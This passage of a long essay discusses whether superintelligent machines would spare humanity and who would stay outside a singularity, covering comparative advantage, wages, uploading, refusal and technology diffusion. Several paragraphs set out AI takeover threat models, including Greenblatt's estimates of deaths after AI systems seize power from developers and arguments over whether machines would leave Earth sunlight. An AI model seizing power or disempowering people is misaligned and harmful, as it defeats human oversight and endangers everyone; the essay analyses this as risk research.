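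*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* is a 2024 essay by Yudkowsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he helped to found. In one of its examples, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
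| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is better at making both hot dogs and buns. But in the six hours it needs to make ten hot dogs, it could make 22.5 buns, while Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make ten hot dogs. So Sylvania should make hot dogs. It makes 45 and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Everyone has as much to eat as before, Freedonia saves an hour, and Sylvania saves five. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog would benefit both.

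If Freedonia becomes a thousand times faster at everything and Sylvania stays the same, then at the same price Sylvania still works 45 hours and saves five. Freedonia saves a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds. If somebody in Freedonia has to spend four seconds arranging the exchange or inspecting the hot dogs, the trade takes more time than it saves. A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, compares this to a toddler who offers to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's help may have negative value once the cook counts the supervision and the spoiled food.

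Land is a bigger problem. In the original example, trade saves Freedonia one hour. If having Sylvania's fields would save it three, Freedonia would do better to take the fields and lose the trade, as long as the conquest took less than two hours. Nothing in the theory of comparative advantage prevents this. The theory compares trading with being left alone. As *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out, this assumes that each side can refuse to trade and keep what it has, which horses never could. In David Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine. A dictator of England who conquered Portugal would still have reason to divide the work efficiently, but the dictator would decide whether the Portuguese benefited.

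Even peaceful trade might not pay people enough to live on. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* illustrates this with a standard production function, Y = A L^a K^b W^c, where Y is output, A technology, L labour, K capital and W land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by s while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c). With c = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage, and a millionfold expansion cuts it to a quarter.

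Better technology could more than make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. But it can't improve forever. Even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, a growing population of machines would compete with people for land and energy. In an economy of humans alone, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and labour becomes scarce. If machines cost less to run than a person costs to feed, wages could stay below subsistence. The essay puts the chance of wages falling that low at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a hundred.

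Optimists make reasonable arguments for a world in which people remain in charge. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that computing power is scarce, so machines will have to specialise, leaving people the work that needs judgement or physical presence. *AGI will not make labor worthless* adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology, and that they own the AI and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. Ownership could matter more than wages, since somebody with shares in the machines can live without a job. But if those who cross own the machines themselves, they receive the profits, and the people outside depend on somebody enforcing whatever rights they still hold.

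A reader of *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* notes that the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and, more recently, about 6.65 million. Most horses lost their economic use, but the population survived because people enjoy riding. The people left outside might likewise survive as a much smaller population if those who crossed happened to like having them around.

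### The price of Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote his essay to disagree with some enthusiasts for rapid AI development, who infer that superintelligences would leave us alone because there is so much else in the solar system to use. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If machines surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture all its energy, they would give up only that fraction by leaving a hole for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

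We couldn't buy the sunlight either, unless we could use it to make something worth more to the machines than what they could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if we could. He also rejects the hope that every superintelligence would be unambitious enough to stop at a few gigawatts. If an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

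Yudkowsky's argument is sound for machines that don't care about us at all, and he claims no more than that. Most of his critics therefore dispute that machines would be so indifferent. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose argument opens *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?*, thinks that people would collectively give up much more than a millionth of their resources to protect the preferences of whatever weak beings exist. A millionth is about 2,200 times the share of the Sun's light that Earth needs, so machines with even a trace of this kindness could leave a hole for that light to reach Earth.

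Arnault was also an awkward example. Commenters on LessWrong, where the essay appears as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, pointed out that he has given around $100 million to charity. One commenter proposed a different comparison, in which you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and expanded it until it made $170 billion. You then ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Arnault would probably agree, because you are asking to keep something you already had. But his agreement would depend on a human sense of fairness, which a machine might not share.

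In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify the disagreement for AI systems that seize power against their developers' intentions. He thinks keeping people alive would mainly delay the machines, probably by less than a month, because they would have to expand more carefully. They would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to spare us, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it.

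A slight motive to protect people might not be enough. Greenblatt gives examples where it could fail, such as when the machines are so impatient that a month matters to them, or when several groups of machines are racing for resources and any group that pauses to protect people falls behind. He guesses that about half of all people would die after such a takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls his discussion low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and a reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance that the machines would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. Survivors might also have to live in a shelter after the oceans had boiled, since protecting people takes fewer resources than protecting the planet.

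The machines might spare us out of self-interest, even if they felt no kindness toward us. A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* suggested that a superintelligence might expect to meet others from elsewhere, and that sparing its makers would take few resources and show those others it can be trusted. Other readers replied that the other superintelligences would learn little about how it treats equals from how it treats creatures who can't retaliate.

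People might also make themselves hard to remove. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that expanding industry would kill people incidentally while they stood by, because people would fight back unless the machines disempowered them almost instantly. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If Benford's "outraged humanity" were dangerous enough to slow the machines but not to defeat them, its resistance could give them a reason to kill people they might otherwise have ignored.

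### Separate niches and a reserved Earth

The two sides might want different things. In 1998 Nielsen questioned whether superintelligent machines would try to dominate us, since very intelligent beings often have no wish to. One example was the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. A more extreme example was our relationship with bacteria. Either humans or bacteria could be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means, because they mostly occupy different niches. Machines might likewise fill a niche that people hardly use, and human life could then go on much as before. We might even use the machines, as we use the *Penicillium* fungus.

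Vinge liked the comparison and added that superintelligences might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he cautioned that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain stuck in our domains. Even the best superintelligences would start here, and the nearest known neutron stars are hundreds of light-years away. If they had to build a large industry in the solar system before they could leave, they would compete with us for a long time.

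Bacteria are also safer than we would be. They are too numerous and widespread for us to exterminate, and we would die without some of them. Neither would be true of people living beside machines with their own industry. Even so, when bacteria harm us, we kill them by the billion with antibiotics and have no concern for them.

The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a more deliberate separation. In his scenario, as Vinge described it in 1998, old-style humans get the Earth while "hardball competition rules elsewhere". The competitors would seem to give up little, since Earth is a small part of the solar system. But they would need some reason to respect the boundary, and hard competition tends to reward whoever ignores it, as in Greenblatt's race. The reserve would need a guardian stronger than any competitor, or an agreement that all of them could enforce. The reserve would also have to include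 Earth's sunlight, because even a preserved Earth would freeze behind a completed shell of solar collectors, or perhaps bake in the shell's waste heat.

Vinge called this a soft takeoff, meaning a slow transition. The slowness would help the people who stay, because they could negotiate for the reserve while those who cross still needed something from them.

### Bargaining power at each stage

People now do nearly all the work that keeps the machines running. An outraged minority could do real damage by cutting cables, refusing permits or going on strike, and American communities have already forced developers to cancel data centres. Outsiders have this power even if they disagree with one another, but it is much stronger when they agree, because a developer can move to a friendlier state or country. Binder considers a lasting ban unlikely because anyone who permitted the robots would soon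 be vastly richer than those who refused.

Robots may take over most tasks but not all of them. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, since everyone who had lost another job could move to the remaining ones. Together these workers could stop the whole economy, but each would be easy to replace because so many others would be looking for work. Countries that make chips or robots would be in a stronger position than any individual, for as long as nobody else could make them.

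Once industry can reproduce itself, outsiders have little left to sell, but they could still destroy it while it is small. It would need land, and protection from the governments around it. That power would not last long, because an automated sector with a thousandth of the world's present output, doubling every year, would match all of that output in ten years. A government that hosted such a sector might protect it against the country's own citizens. Binder compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers can ignore people they don't need as taxpayers. A government with automated weapons would hardly need its citizens as soldiers either.

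When the automated economy is larger than everything outside it and can defend itself, threats and strikes by people outside no longer work. Trade continues only if it is worthwhile for those inside, and the people outside live on whatever those inside choose to leave them or have promised them. The people outside would have had to obtain such promises years earlier, while they could still refuse to supply chips. They could no longer punish anyone for breaking those promises.

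## Who would refuse to join, and whether refusal is reasonable

Some of the people who remain outside a singularity might have chosen to. Adrian Tymes (2000) raised this possibility in *Incomplete Singularity*, an October post to the Extropians list, after wondering why so many friends and relatives refuse cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Tymes suggested that people often define themselves partly by whether they mean to live forever or to die one day. Many expect that by seventy or eighty they will have done everything they want and be tired of life. Pressing them to want more means asking them to give up their sense of who they are.

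Tymes feared that the same thing would happen with the singularity. The Industrial Revolution brought a finite series of changes that people could adopt gradually, but the singularity would bring endless change. Only people who wanted that could benefit, and they might be a small fraction of humanity. This argument leads to Benford's conclusion that most people won't take part, but it doesn't depend on friction, because people might turn down even a technology that was free and worked perfectly.

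Many people say they would rather not live forever. Of the roughly 1,100 philosophers who answered a 2020 survey question on whether they would choose immortality, 45% leaned towards yes and 41% towards no. But Samantha Atkins (2000), replying to Tymes, doubted that the change would have to be endless for everyone. Atkins saw little use in being immortal if you had to rush to adopt every advance and couldn't spend an eon on whatever you liked. On this view, people could accept part of what was offered and stop there, and Tymes's small fraction would include only those who wanted to keep going.

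### What makes a refusal informed

Sandberg (2000) thought it completely acceptable to decline because of one's values, and added that those who did so would make humanity more diverse. He expected ethical post-humans to want people to stay behind for that reason, and not out of habit or because they had the facts wrong. Post-humans would therefore give everyone an unbiased picture of what they were missing. (Another member of the list, J. R. Molloy (2000), expected to stay behind because of age and cost, whatever the picture showed.)

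Tymes asked how people who can't comprehend the way forward could have anything but mistaken information about it. If nobody who stays behind comprehends it, perhaps that is why they stay, rather than because of their values. Tymes had seen a mild version of this in the workplace. After Tymes taught some non-technical colleagues to write small programs that saved them time, others watched them save time and still didn't see the point.

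Sandberg answered that ignorance is easy to cure when people have their facts wrong or only need a chance to ask questions, but much harder to cure when their values determine which sources they will listen to. He admitted that it is hard to say where education ends and coercion begins.

Tymes's standard is probably too strict. Patients consent to operations they could never perform or explain. They need to know the risks, whether the effects are permanent and how earlier patients have fared. Post-humans could report facts like these in human terms, even if they couldn't convey what their lives were like. The difficulty remains for anyone whose decision depends on knowing what post-human life is like.

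### Choosing a life nobody can imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people already face choices of this kind. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire, a harmless one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires. They tell you that it's fabulous but that you can't understand what it's like until you are one.

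In standard decision theory, you assign a value to each outcome and choose the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that you can't assign that value if it depends on what the experience would be like for you and you can't know that beforehand. The same is true of tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time, but little is at stake, so you can toss a coin. Becoming a vampire would change what you care about as well as what you know. Paul finds the same structure in a deaf person's decision about a cochlear implant and the decision to have a first child.

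Becoming post-human seems to fit the pattern Paul describes, but her argument is not a reason to refuse. She notes that you also can't know what you would miss by staying human. Even staying would be partly unfamiliar, since nobody has lived beside minds far beyond their own. Her argument rules out deciding by imagining both lives and picking the better one, but people can still decide on other grounds, such as the chance of dying in the process, their duties to others and whether they could change back.

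People deciding whether to join may have reason not to rely on those who have gone first. Paul considers someone who is happily childless and doesn't want children. If all the research showed that parents come to value parenthood far more than their old lives, maximising value would seem to require this person to give up their present self, with its preferences, for a future self with different ones. Paul calls this a kind of self-alienation. In the discussion after Paul's talk, the psychologist Molly Crockett added that people come to prefer what they have chosen. The enthusiasm of post-humans would then be weak evidence in favour of joining, because a process that changes what people want could leave them satisfied with almost anything.

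### Attachment to human goods

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people should judge radical enhancement by the values they have now, not the values it would give them. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, he defines radical enhancement as raising abilities "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". He accepts some moderate enhancement, to levels within or close to the present human range. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) describes his position as a middle ground, on which modest enhancement is good for a person but radical enhancement may not be.

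Part of Agar's case is about achievement. People enjoy a great race or a scientific discovery partly because they can accurately imagine what it took, which Agar calls veridical engagement. They can't do this with feats far outside the human range. According to Jamie Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar's earlier book, *Humanity's End*, argues more broadly that human art, relationships and even morality have a value relative to our species, and that we have no evidence post-humans would value any of these things. Bostrom had predicted that post-humans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics. Bronstein sides with Agar, observing that though we are closely related to chimpanzees, few of us much enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair.

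The chimpanzee example can also support the case for joining. Hardly anyone would give up music and friendship to regain the pleasures of grooming, so a mind can lose an old good and gain better ones. Agar could reply that this judgment rests on human values and that a chimpanzee might disagree. Neither species can judge the matter neutrally. People can still reasonably keep what they love and know to be good, but those who give it up aren't necessarily making a mistake.

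A harder problem for Agar is that people could become post-human through a series of moderate enhancements. They would judge each enhancement by the values they held just before it, and their original selves might have rejected the final result. Someone who shares Agar's worry would have to decide in advance where to stop, and might no longer agree with that decision when they got there.

Agar also argues from precaution that when an outcome is unknown and possibly bad, its supporters should show that they can avoid the worst. This is mainly an argument against creating post-humans at all. Once they exist, a person who refuses to become one is still exposed to whatever they do, perhaps more than someone who joins. Refusal also has a known downside if joining would have prevented that person's death from old age.

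### Whether the person who uploads survives

A more basic reason to refuse uploading is that it might kill you. David Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that an upload would probably be conscious if its parts interacted exactly as the parts of the original brain did. But it might still be someone else. If somebody made an exact duplicate of you and then killed you, the duplicate would live on with the same kinds of experience you had, but you would be dead.

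Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without damaging it and starts a copy on a computer. Chalmers calls the two BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave, who still has Dave's house and friends, regards himself as Dave and DigiDave as a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave in this case, why would he be Dave if the scan had destroyed the brain? One reply is that a person survives as whoever most closely continues him, which is DigiDave only when BioDave is gone. That makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks optimists about uploading do better to treat the scan as fission, in which Dave survives as both.

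The opposite view is that Dave would survive. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that work identically, so that after 100 months the whole brain is artificial. It is hard to name the month in which he died. If the surgeons instead replaced one neuron at a time, anyone who insisted that he died at a particular step would have to believe that replacing a single neuron can kill. The surgeons could also do the work in hours or seconds, and it isn't obvious why doing it all at once should be different. A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages matter. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, most people would call it the same ship, but if they build a duplicate from scratch, it is arguably a new one.

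Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, though he would hesitate to undergo it himself. He is reasonably confident that they would survive gradual uploading. Other philosophers are more doubtful. In the 2020 survey, about a thousand philosophers answered a question about replacing the brain with a digital emulation; 54% leaned towards calling it death and 28% towards survival.

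With opinion this divided, refusing destructive uploading looks reasonable for a healthy thirty-year-old, who would be risking decades of life. It is less clearly reasonable for someone with a week to live. A safe form of gradual uploading would remove much of the doubt, but Chalmers warns that it may not arrive in his lifetime. Non-destructive uploading avoids the risk of death, but BioDave, the original, wakes up still human while DigiDave, the upload, joins the singularity. Unless fission is the right account, DigiDave is someone else and BioDave remains outside.

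People may also want to wait until others have tried uploading. Spudboy100 (2000), a pseudonymous member of the Extropians list, imagined an uploaded Sandberg whose jokes had become unemotional and who had no questions of his own. In this scenario, his friends and family eventually had him declared dead. Sandberg agreed that he would much rather be on the research team than the first upload. If everyone sensibly waited for somebody else, though, nobody would find out whether the process was safe. Sandberg pointed out that society needs people to test dangerous technologies early, although they benefit little themselves, and wondered how to make it worth their while.

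Anyone who refuses will still need a place in the resulting world. Chalmers's longer 2010 paper, from which the essay comes, lists four outcomes for humans in a world with greater-than-human machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He much prefers integration, by which he means becoming superintelligent ourselves through enhancement or uploading. He compares isolation to a society shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may not work at all, because the machines would be so much faster, and that it could make our lives less significant.

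A person who refuses integration can expect isolation or inferiority at best. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what makes life significant. Someone who wants to advance human knowledge might find it unbearable that machines had already made every discovery, while a person who cares mostly about family, worship or a garden might lose very little.

### Religion, and what people say about brain implants

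Religious commitment is another common reason for refusing. The best survey evidence concerns brain implants, which are a long way short of post-humanity. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (March 2022) reports that 78% of American adults would not want a computer chip in the brain that let them process information better, while 20% would. Among the highly religious, 81% thought that widespread use of such chips would be meddling with nature and crossing a line, compared with half of those with little religious commitment.

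*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and Francis, 2023) cites earlier research in which people who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading, while religious belief may have had the opposite effect. Opposition makes sense given what believers hold, since someone who expects an afterlife gives up less by dying and may think that a copy on a computer has no soul. An unbiased account from post-humans would be unlikely to change such a person's mind, because it could describe post-human life in detail without settling whether there is a God.

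The objection about meddling with nature is harder to apply consistently. In the Pew survey, 77% of Americans favoured implants that would help paralysed people to move, and 64% favoured implants to treat mental decline in old age. Most people seem to accept a chip that restores what someone has lost. But a treatment that restored people's minds at 90, 150 and 300 would change human life profoundly, even if it raised no one above the level of a healthy adult.

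Religion can't be the whole explanation, because no more than a third of any group in the survey wanted the implant. Much of the reluctance concerned practical details. If people could switch the effects on and off, 59% would find widespread use more acceptable, and 53% would if no surgery were involved. An off switch would also partly solve Paul's problem, since people could try the new life and then return. It would help less with a radical change, because someone who had returned to human abilities might no longer understand why they had liked the new life or why they had come back.

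These opinions may also not be firm. Only 5% of those surveyed had heard a lot about the idea, and 32% had heard a little. In an earlier survey by Pew Research Center (2016), 32% wanted an implant that would greatly improve their concentration and ability to process information, and 66% did not. The question was worded differently, so the fall from 32% to 20% may not mean that Americans have become more reluctant.

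### People who already refuse

Answers about imaginary implants don't show what people do when a technology is available. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 51% of whom never used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. The share ranged from 34% of people under 30 to 77% of those aged 65 or over. Of the non-users, 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information, and 45% cited distrust of the answers. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year, and 5% thought it very or extremely likely.

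These people are declining a product, and most of their reasons would not apply to a longer life or a better memory. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's answers might still accept a cure for ageing. But the survey does show that half a population can leave a powerful and easily available technology alone, and that many of them aren't interested in it. That may change. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that the share of users rose from 33% to 49% in two years, so on balance about a quarter of non-users had started. The new users were not necessarily enthusiasts, since only 16% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years.

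The Amish, a Christian group in North America known for travelling by horse and buggy, have refused many modern technologies for generations, but not all of them. Each congregation sets rules for its members and considers how a device would affect family and community life before allowing it. The rules vary between groups, and some related churches allow cars.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* leaves out those car-driving churches and still counts 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, up 32% since 2017. At least 85% of children join the church as young adults. But almost nobody joins from outside. Penn State researchers found only 154 people who had done so in the past 70 or 80 years.

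The Amish depend on births and on a way of life that most of their children choose to keep. An average Amish couple has five or more children. If 85% of five children stay, more than four people replace the two parents, and the community would roughly keep its size even if only 40% stayed. A group of refusers with two children per couple would shrink by about 80% in ten generations if it lost 15% of each generation.

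The Amish also show that refusal can be collective. A family without a car is at little disadvantage when its neighbours, church and work are all close enough to reach by horse. But the Amish live beside people who are no more intelligent than they are, whose laws protect them and who buy what they make. Young people who leave tend to settle nearby and can still visit home and talk to everyone there, which might be much harder for a child who became post-human.

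### When friends, children and rivals join

The Extropians discussed refusal again in January 2002. In *Re: We're stuck with each other*, Yudkowsky (2002) predicted that people who turned down immortality would be a minority once the offer was real. Harvey Newstrom had argued that most people were already refusing it, since they smoke and won't wear seat belts or eat healthily. Yudkowsky replied that all these ways of living longer require something, such as money or willpower, whereas joining would eventually require only saying "yes". He doubted that anyone could go on with a messed-up life while watching other people become truly happy.

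Chalmers makes a similar prediction about doubts over uploading. Once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, he expects few to believe that these people have lost consciousness or died. He is probably right, but the relatives' behaviour would be little evidence against the doubters. In his thought experiment the artificial parts do exactly what the old ones did, so the relatives would behave normally and insist that they felt the same whether or not the doubters were right. Refusal could disappear because the doubters had got used to uploads, without anyone having answered their objections.

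Rivals create a different kind of pressure, because people who stay the same fall behind when their competitors improve. Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain implant if such implants became widespread. Something like this may be happening with chatbots, which 38% of employed adults use for tasks at work, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The pressure can affect even people who wish the technology didn't exist. One contributor to the Extropians list, in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper*, was terrified of the singularity and would probably have lobbied to stop it if that had seemed possible. Since it didn't, the contributor planned to adopt early and hope that it wasn't like jumping off a cliff.

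Refusal is therefore likely to be fairly stable among people who have a community that shares it, a livelihood that doesn't depend on competing with those who have crossed, and children who mostly agree. An isolated office worker who is merely uninterested has none of these supports, so that worker's refusal is less likely to last. If most refusers are like the office worker, Yudkowsky will be right about the numbers, and Tymes's small fraction could become a majority within a generation or two.

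### What a protected right to stay would require

Atkins wasn't sure that people should have a right to refuse. We don't let children kill themselves by accident, and Atkins asked why immortals should let people die because they haven't yet understood that death is optional. Atkins saw three options for people who refused: those who had joined could overrule them for their own good, leave them the Earth or somewhere like it, or put them in a virtual world where they could live out their choices, including "death", until they changed their minds.

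The virtual world would only appear to respect refusal. Its inhabitants would believe they were living and dying as humans, but somebody would have moved them into a computer and wouldn't let them die. A real right to stay would have to include a right not to be altered or copied without consent. It would also have to include a right to die, which the people who inspired Tymes's argument were asking for.

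Consent would mean little if refusing left people unable to earn a living. Pew Research Center reports that some American states have banned employers from requiring staff to have microchips or other implants, a small precedent for protecting people who refuse. But such a law can't make an employer hire an unaltered person when an enhanced applicant does the job better. Refusers would need land, energy and an income that didn't depend on competing with enhanced workers, and someone able and willing to enforce their claim to all three.

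Refusers would also need information, but providing it could easily turn into pressure. Yudkowsky suggested that they might stay on Earth while everyone else lived elsewhere, which would spare them the anguish of watching. This would make it easier to keep refusing, but they would lose much of the information Sandberg thought people needed. Close contact would keep them informed but could put pressure on them to join. Yudkowsky saw few good reasons to keep a human mind longer than necessary, but thought one might be to stay in touch with the undecided for a couple of years and persuade as many as possible to join. If post-humans did the persuading instead, they might be able to win over almost anyone, whatever that person's values. A fair arrangement might let refusers decide how much contact they had and hear from other humans who had looked into the offer and turned it down.

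The offer to join would have to stay open, since a person who refuses at thirty may think differently at eighty. Children are a harder case. Parents who refuse for themselves could let their children decide as adults, as the Amish let young people choose whether to join the church. But if some enhancement worked only on a developing brain, parents would be deciding for the child whether they enhanced or waited, and the child might grow up to be glad of either choice.

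## Who would be left out without choosing it

Many people might want to join but be unable to. How many depends partly on how quickly the technology reaches them. In the 1998 discussion, Sandberg reasoned that if technology builds on itself faster than knowledge of it spreads, the differences between groups will grow, and if technology grows exponentially, so will they. He asked whether the forces that spread technology are strong enough to keep these differences finite, or whether one small group might come to dominate everyone else.

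### What widens the gap and what narrows it

Whoever gets a useful technology early gains an advantage that helps them get the next one early too. Rich countries can also afford more scientists and engineers, whose work makes those countries richer still. Sandberg cited a 1995 article on researchers in developing nations, many of whom could not afford the important journals in their fields and seldom published in them.

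On the other side, Sandberg listed trade, gifts and open publication. Unlike most goods, information stays with the seller after a sale. Scientists mostly give it away, so someone who has contributed nothing can start from the latest results. Teaching other people also makes them better customers. But Sandberg noted that people with advanced knowledge may trade it mainly with one another, since everyone else has little to offer in return.

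Sandberg thought specialization would make it hard for a small group to get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, a project needs experts from more fields, so a group below a certain size can't keep advancing alone. It could hire the experts it lacks, but it would have to grow to do so. He guessed that the minimum size lay somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

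In 1998 all experts were people, but a company that ran the equivalent of millions of top researchers on its own computers, as Chan and colleagues think possible, would have much less reason to hire anyone. It would still need chips and electricity from outside, but the most important brake Sandberg lists would be considerably weaker.

Sandberg also observed that new technologies tend to spread slowly among enthusiasts and the rich, then quickly, and level off once most people have them. Swedes in the 1980s called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", but by 1998 so many of them had one that owning it was no longer a sign of status. Each new technology seemed to spread faster than the last, but he cautioned that this speed has to be compared with how often new technologies appear. If a device takes ten years to reach everyone, late buyers catch up when its successor arrives after twenty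 years, but they are always about ten versions behind when a new version arrives every year.

### A model of catching up

The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had already put this comparison into an equation. Let T be the level of the best available technology, which grows at rate g, and let A be the level that followers actually use. Followers close the gap at a rate d:

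dA/dt = d(T − A)

In the long run, A grows as fast as T, so dA/dt also equals gA. Setting the two expressions equal gives A/T = d/(d + g), the share of the frontier at which followers settle.

Suppose d is 0.1 a year. If the frontier stood still, followers would close half the gap in about seven years. If the frontier's growth rate, g, is 0.03 a year, they settle at 77% of the frontier. If g is 1, so that the frontier advances 2.7-fold every year, they settle at 9%. Faster growth at the frontier is enough to leave followers further behind, even if nobody shuts them out.

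The followers may still be getting richer. Suppose they are at 77% of the frontier when g jumps from 0.03 to 1. After a year they fall to 32%, but their technology is 12% better than it was at the jump. After two years they are at 17%, and their technology is 60% better than at the jump. Eventually it improves 2.7-fold every year, as the frontier does.

Measured in time, they are closer to the leaders in the fast case, where they use what the leaders had about two and a half years earlier, than in the slow case, where the lag is almost nine years. The shorter lag seems reassuring when the technology is medicine or cheap energy, but less so if the leaders became superhuman during those two and a half years.

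One response to Sandberg is that, in the model, the ratio between leaders and followers stays finite as long as d is above zero, although the absolute difference keeps growing. But the model assumes that followers learn faster the further behind they are. They might instead find the newest methods harder to use because they lack the training or equipment. One way to represent this is to multiply the right-hand side of the equation by A/T. If g is smaller than d, followers then settle at 1 − g/d of the frontier, or 70% in the slow case. If g is larger, their level relative to the frontier falls towards zero. With g at 1 and d at 0.1, they can improve by only about 10% a year while the frontier advances 2.7-fold.

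The original equation seems better suited to products that work for people who don't understand them, such as vaccines and phones, while the harsher one fits methods that people have to master. If Vinge is right that people would find post-human progress hard to understand, outsiders might get many of its products but few of its methods.

Nelson and Phelps thought that d depended on education. American farmers with more schooling adopted good innovations earlier because they could judge what they read in farm journals, while others prudently waited to see whether their neighbours succeeded. An AI adviser could do some of that judging for anyone who had one, so AI might raise d as well as g. To keep followers at 77% when g is 1, d would have to rise to 3.3, which means closing half of any gap in two and a half months. That is conceivable for downloadable software, but much harder to believe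 for power stations.

Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple". In these models, the frontier advances regardless of what the followers do, and nobody hides a discovery or refuses to sell it. The equation also does not account for who owns the technology.

### Who uses AI now

The spread of chatbots gives some idea of how quickly a powerful technology reaches different people, though using one is a long way from becoming post-human. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (tools that produce text, images or code). The estimates below for late 2025 and early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and the latest ones come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The early 2025 estimates are calculated from the increases reported in The Decoder's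 *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean richer and poorer countries.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | South as a share of North |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
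| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The gap between North and South has widened in percentage points every time, but the ratio has barely moved. Both groups are growing at about the same proportional rate, as leaders and followers do in the long run in the Nelson–Phelps model. At its latest pace of 0.8 points a quarter, the South would need about four years to reach the North's present level. If AI made research ten times faster, as in Ord's example, a four-year delay would equal forty years of progress at today's speed.

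These estimates are rough. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* reports that they rely mainly on data from Windows computers and Microsoft's own products, with partial data from Apple devices and poor data for Russia, Iran and China. Microsoft plans to count more services in its next report, and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* says this should raise China's figure in particular.

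According to Key4biz's *L'Italia al 26° posto per l'uso dell'AI generativa secondo Microsoft*, a person also counts as a user after using a tool only once in the period. Someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe counts as much as an engineer who directs AI systems all day, so the inequality in what people get from AI is probably greater than the table shows. But many non-users could use AI and would rather not.

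South Korea's experience suggests that a country can raise its own d. Its share of users rose by nearly 15 points in a year, which Key4biz credits to government investment and the introduction of AI in schools, workplaces and public services. The models' improved Korean also mattered. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5 scored a perfect 100. GPT-4o was the first such model that many Koreans found useful for everyday tasks.

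### Price, electricity and computers

Price is the most obvious barrier. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) worried that even if everyone gained, the richest might gain so much faster that they and everyone else became different species. His example was near-immortality. He argued that changing a living body reliably would be a software problem, and that software was not improving nearly as fast as computer hardware. Software broke easily, and larger programs accumulated more old code and more incompatibilities. If that continued, near-immortality would be expensive, and only the richest would become "virtual Gods to the rest of us".

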